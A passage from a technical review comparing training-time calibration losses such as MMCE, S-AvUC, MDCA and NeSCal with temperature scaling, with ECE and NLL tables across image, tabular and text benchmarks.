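Five of the settings use images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet, and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) with a ResNet-50. Three use the tabular datasets Helena, Jannis and Covertype. The other three use text from 20 Newsgroups and two sets of Amazon reviews.

Within each setting, every method had the same data splits, batch size and maximum training length. Horowitz and Gal chose each method's hyperparameters by validation NLL, averaged over two seeds, and usually reported test results over four seeds. They tried up to six weights each for MMCE and MDCA. For S-AvUC, they tuned κ, T and β one after another, trying up to three values for each.

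They also kept the checkpoint with the best validation NLL instead of the last one, which probably removed much of the overconfidence before any calibration loss could reduce it. Their plain ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.90% on CIFAR-100, about a third of what Guo and colleagues had measured for a 110-layer ResNet. The calibration losses therefore had less to correct than in most earlier experiments.

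The table gives test ECE in per cent, with 15 equal-width bins.

| Setting | Cross-entropy | Then TS | MMCE | Then TS | S-AvUC | Then TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.75 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 3.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 | 1.61 | 6.02 | 1.81 | 5.83 | 1.88 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 8.19 | 1.86 | 7.45 | 1.92 | 7.03 | 1.85 |
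| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.75 | 1.98 | 4.56 | 1.80 | 6.27 | 1.39 |
| Helena | 1.36 | 2.19 | 1.53 | 2.18 | 1.36 | 2.15 |
| Jannis | 1.51 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 1.01 | 2.55 | 1.08 |
| Covertype | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.72 | 2.08 | 5.30 | 3.81 | 5.18 | 2.66 |
| Amazon, five classes | 8.14 | 4.84 | 7.49 | 4.11 | 7.80 | 4.77 |
| Amazon, two classes | 3.07 | 2.68 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2.58 | 2.69 |

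MMCE alone lowered ECE in eight of the eleven settings, but temperature scaling of the plain network usually lowered it further. With MDCA included, the scaled plain network had a lower ECE than the unscaled network trained with a calibration loss in 26 of 33 comparisons. Five of the seven exceptions are on Helena and Covertype, where the plain network was already well calibrated and scaling made its calibration slightly worse. The other two are on the two-class Amazon reviews, where only MMCE gave a much lower ECE than scaling.

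Temperature scaling also removed most of the differences between methods. In the four CIFAR settings, the gap between the best and the worst of the eight methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points afterwards. When both networks were scaled, the calibration losses had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in only 14 of the 33 comparisons.

MMCE worked better on CIFAR-10 in Horowitz and Gal's experiments than in those Mukhoti and colleagues ran in 2020, where it did little to reduce overconfidence. Horowitz and Gal's MMCE network was nearly calibrated before temperature scaling, which hardly changed its ECE. The choice of checkpoint and the tuning of the MMCE weight may explain the difference, but neither paper isolates their effects.

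### What is left after rescaling

The table gives NLL after temperature scaling, which mainly reflects how informative a network's outputs are, for nine of the settings (lower is better).

| Setting | Cross-entropy | MMCE | MDCA | S-AvUC | Focal loss | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
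| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.807 | 0.831 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.761 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.442 | 1.461 | 1.410 | 1.407 | 1.495 | 1.410 |
| Helena | 2.562 | 2.562 | 2.565 | 2.562 | 2.591 | 2.550 |
| Jannis | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Covertype | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.729 |

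After temperature scaling, MMCE did worse than cross-entropy in all five image settings, by about three standard errors or more in three of them (the two on CIFAR-10 and the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100). It also lowered accuracy in all five, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Before scaling, MMCE had the lower NLL on CIFAR-10 (0.203 against 0.207 with ResNet-50). Training with MMCE had improved the network's calibration but made it somewhat worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Temperature scaling gave the cross-entropy network the same calibration without that loss.

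S-AvUC made little difference on CIFAR. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, its NLL before scaling matched cross-entropy's to four decimal places. Selection by NLL may have favoured a weak S-AvUC term, and Horowitz and Gal used batches of 128, not 512 as Karandikar and colleagues did.

The size of the selection effect is known only for NeSCal. When Horowitz and Gal selected its settings by ECE instead of NLL, its ECE fell by 0.85 percentage points on average, but its NLL rose by 0.017. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, ECE fell from 3.95% to 2.47% and NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871. Horowitz and Gal report similar trade-offs for the other methods.

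Tiny-ImageNet is the most favourable image setting for S-AvUC. The loss raised ECE from 5.75% to 6.27% before temperature scaling, but after scaling it had the lowest ECE and NLL of all eight methods. This is expected of a loss that rewards separating right from wrong predictions and ignores calibration, since S-AvUC improves the separation and temperature scaling then corrects the confidence. However, its lead over cross-entropy in NLL is only about one and a half standard errors.

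A more direct test of separation ranks predictions by confidence, drops the least confident ones step by step, and averages the error rate of those that remain. On Tiny-ImageNet, this average was 12.3% with S-AvUC and 12.9% with cross-entropy. With the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, S-AvUC was slightly worse than cross-entropy, at 6.3% against 6.1%, and MMCE was at 6.5%. So S-AvUC does not reliably improve separation, which is its main purpose.

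MDCA is meant to improve class-wise calibration, but it rarely did so in Horowitz and Gal's comparison. Its class-wise error was lower than cross-entropy's in two of ten settings, higher in three and the same to two decimal places in five. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues had found consistent improvements, but Horowitz and Gal did not pair MDCA with focal loss, and they trained the whole network, whereas Hebbalaguppe's group had trained extra layers on top of a frozen one.

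On the tabular data, none of the three losses changed the scaled NLL by more than 0.004. The networks trained on this data were small and close to calibrated from the start.

### Text, and classifiers built on a language model

MMCE had its best results on text. On 20 Newsgroups it lowered the scaled NLL from 0.731 with cross-entropy to 0.697, probably because it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.1%. However, its ECE after scaling was 3.81%, compared with 2.08% for cross-entropy. Label smoothing, a simple penalty on confidence, did much better than either, with an accuracy of 83.2% and a scaled NLL of 0.636.

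The Amazon settings are the closest in this comparison to language-model fine-tuning. Horowitz and Gal fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, then froze it and trained a small classifier on its outputs. They used the calibration losses only to train that classifier. The two-class version had 7,264 training reviews and the five-class version had 14,602.

The clearest success for any of the three losses was on the two-class reviews, where MMCE without rescaling had an NLL of 0.203, compared with 0.225 for cross-entropy. Horowitz and Gal also applied five post-hoc methods to every network, including some that adjust confidence according to where an input lies among the network's internal features. The best of the five lowered cross-entropy's NLL to 0.211, still above that of unscaled MMCE. Accuracy was nearly the same for both losses (91.8% and 91.7%), so the gain was mostly in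 the probabilities.

On the five-class reviews, MMCE lowered ECE from 8.14% to 7.49% before temperature scaling and from 4.84% to 4.11% after it. Temperature scaling left unusually large errors here, which gives a training loss more room to help. But both results come from a small classifier on fixed features, and they could differ if MMCE were used to update the language model's own weights.

### Why the rival method did better

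NeSCal first trains the network on cross-entropy, then links each training example to the ten others whose internal features are most similar. For the rest of training, it penalises differences between the predicted probabilities of linked examples, without measuring calibration, and gradually reduces the penalty to zero. NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven settings, before and after temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest NLL of all eight methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings.

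Horowitz and Gal explain why such a penalty can complement a temperature. Take two similar inputs, i and j, for which the network predicts the same class. Let e be confidence minus the true chance of being right, which is written a here. Replacing both confidences by their average reduces the expected squared error of the pair exactly when

(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < E[(eᵢ − eⱼ)²],

where the expectation is over repeated training runs.

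Suppose two neighbours have true chances of 0.80 and 0.75 and confidences of 0.90 and 0.70. The errors are +0.10 and −0.05, and their squares add up to 0.0125. Averaging sets both confidences to 0.80 and cuts the sum to 0.0025. If instead both confidences are too high by 0.10, averaging raises the sum slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0213. Averaging reduces errors that differ between neighbours but leaves the error they share, which temperature scaling removes.

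On artificial data, when some regions were overconfident and others underconfident, NeSCal had a smaller error than a plain network with the best temperature, even though that temperature was chosen on the test set. When the errors all had the same sign, NeSCal did worse than both the network with the best temperature and plain cross-entropy.

Horowitz and Gal tried more settings for NeSCal than for its competitors. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, they tried 35 combinations of starting epoch and weight for NeSCal and at most six weights for MMCE. The larger search is probably not the main reason for NeSCal's lead, though. In the same setting, linking each example to its real neighbours gave an NLL of 0.803. Linking it to random examples instead, with a penalty of matching size, gave 0.879, the same as cross-entropy with no penalty.

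### Whether good calibration survives rescaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that regularised networks can be better calibrated than networks trained with plain cross-entropy before temperature scaling, but worse calibrated after it. They compared plain cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits, using a 32-layer ResNet for images and a small convolutional network for 20 Newsgroups. The table gives ECE in per cent, before and after temperature scaling.

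| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before temperature scaling, networks trained with cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset. After temperature scaling, they had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a regularised network. With histogram binning instead, they had the lowest ECE in all 12.

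Their explanation is that regularisation erases the difference between easy and hard examples. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. With cross-entropy, the largest logit varied widely and was generally lower for images learned late. With label smoothing and the logit penalty, the logits of easy and hard images fell into the same narrow range.

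A two-class example shows why temperature scaling cannot undo this. Half the predictions are easy and right 99% of the time, and the other half are hard and right 80% of the time.

| Quantity | Accuracy | Network A | A, best temperature | Network B | B, best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Hard half | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ECE | – | 7.6% | 0% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

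Network A is overconfident everywhere, but its logits are exactly twice the right size, so a temperature of 2 fixes both halves. Network B's confidence is right on average but wrong in each half, and a single temperature cannot widen the gap between the halves in the proportion needed. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the regularised networks were still overconfident on their least certain predictions after scaling.

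They chose each penalty's strength by the ECE it gave on the test data before temperature scaling. This favours the regularised networks in the first comparison, but puts them at a disadvantage in the second, because someone who planned to use temperature scaling would choose a weaker penalty. A further experiment partly addresses this problem by applying label smoothing at five strengths and giving each network the best possible temperature. ECE after scaling was generally higher with stronger smoothing.

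An inverse focal loss, −(1 + q)^γ × log q, does the opposite of regularisation by giving more weight to examples that the network already gets right with high confidence. It made overconfidence worse, as intended, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues did not test MMCE or S-AvUC, but MMCE's higher NLL on images after scaling fits their argument. Horowitz and Gal's results for focal loss fit it only partly. With ResNet-50, focal loss had a higher ECE than cross-entropy after scaling (0.91% against 0.64% on CIFAR-10, 2.08% against 1.61% on CIFAR-100), as the argument predicts. But its NLL after scaling was lower than cross-entropy's in all four CIFAR settings. Regularisation can make a network harder to calibrate with one temperature while making its outputs more informative.

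Tao and colleagues ranked networks by ECE before and after scaling and found almost no correlation between the two rankings, both among their convolutional networks and among 11 vision transformers. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

They also trained six standard convolutional networks with each of three losses: cross-entropy, focal loss and MMCE. The correlation was again small on CIFAR-10 and was negative on CIFAR-100. With only six networks, correlations between about −0.7 and 0.7 can easily arise by chance. These rankings also compare architectures trained with the same loss, so they cannot show whether MMCE beats cross-entropy after scaling.

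Horowitz and Gal's figures can be used to rank eight training methods on the same architecture, which is a more relevant comparison. Across these methods, the correlation between ECE before and after scaling is 0.07 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, −0.14 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, −0.14 on Tiny-ImageNet and −0.64 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. In the last setting, the three best-calibrated methods before scaling (label smoothing, focal loss and a variant of label smoothing) were the three worst afterwards.

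Temperature scaling leaves calibration errors of one or two per cent, and sampling noise accounts for much of the ranking among errors that small. A correlation near zero therefore does not by itself mean that good calibration is harmful. The negative correlation on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain by noise, and Wang and colleagues would predict it.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

One might expect a training loss to help most when the inputs change after training. Horowitz and Gal tested their image networks on 14 or 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives mean ECE in per cent, without temperature scaling.

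| Setting | Cross-entropy | MMCE | S-AvUC | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 15.89 | 8.80 | 16.45 | 8.89 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 17.43 | 9.48 | 18.11 | 10.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.36 | 21.44 | 21.18 | 12.83 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 25.46 | 24.04 | 23.79 | 16.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.21 | 20.41 | 22.83 | 13.88 |

MMCE nearly halved ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lowered NLL from 1.24 to 0.98 with ResNet-50, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it made almost no difference with ResNet-50 and little with the Wide ResNet. Focal loss helped everywhere, but S-AvUC did not help consistently.

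As in the experiments by Karandikar's group, the losses may have produced these gains by lowering confidence overall. In all ten comparisons with cross-entropy, MMCE and S-AvUC lowered ECE on corrupted images whenever they lowered it on clean images, and never otherwise. The comparisons lacked a temperature-scaled baseline, so they are weak evidence that a training loss is needed under distribution shift.

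AvUC had also done well at recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in Krishnan and Tickoo's Bayesian networks, but S-AvUC did less well in non-Bayesian ones. Horowitz and Gal measured how often a network gave a house-number photograph lower confidence than an ordinary test image. S-AvUC raised this rate in only one of five settings, from 90.0% to 91.9% with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. MMCE raised it in three settings, including that one, where the rate reached 97.6%.

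### Training without held-out data

Training with a calibration loss still requires held-out data to choose the loss's weight. *Calibration in One Go* used no calibration loss but also relied on a validation set.

Without held-out data, the weight would have to come from another dataset, and it might not transfer. Wang and colleagues trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the best strength of all three regularisers fell as the training set grew. The best amount of label smoothing was 0.01 on house numbers and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Tao and colleagues found that the architectures with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 did not have the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, and the same was true when they trained networks with MMCE.

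One of Horowitz and Gal's experiments shows that ECE alone can make poorly suited settings look good. They replaced 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones and trained NeSCal with the settings they had chosen for clean labels. ECE fell in all four cases, but NLL improved in only one. With ResNet-50 and 40% noise, ECE fell from 16.0% to 9.7%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.0% to 57.0%.

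Temperature scaling also needs very little data. Wang and colleagues varied the validation set between about 1,000 and 5,000 images, and between about 200 and 1,000 documents for 20 Newsgroups. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE even with the smaller sets, whereas histogram binning needed more examples. A calibration loss could therefore have an advantage in data requirements only when a task has too few spare examples to fit a temperature, but a reliable weight for the loss is available from another source.

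Medical segmentation comes closest to that situation, because a hospital may have only a handful of labelled scans to spare. On the heart scans of Barfoot and colleagues, the soft-binned loss did better than temperature scaling even though its weight was not tuned. However, the loss somewhat reduced overlap, and the temperature it was compared against may have been poorly fitted.
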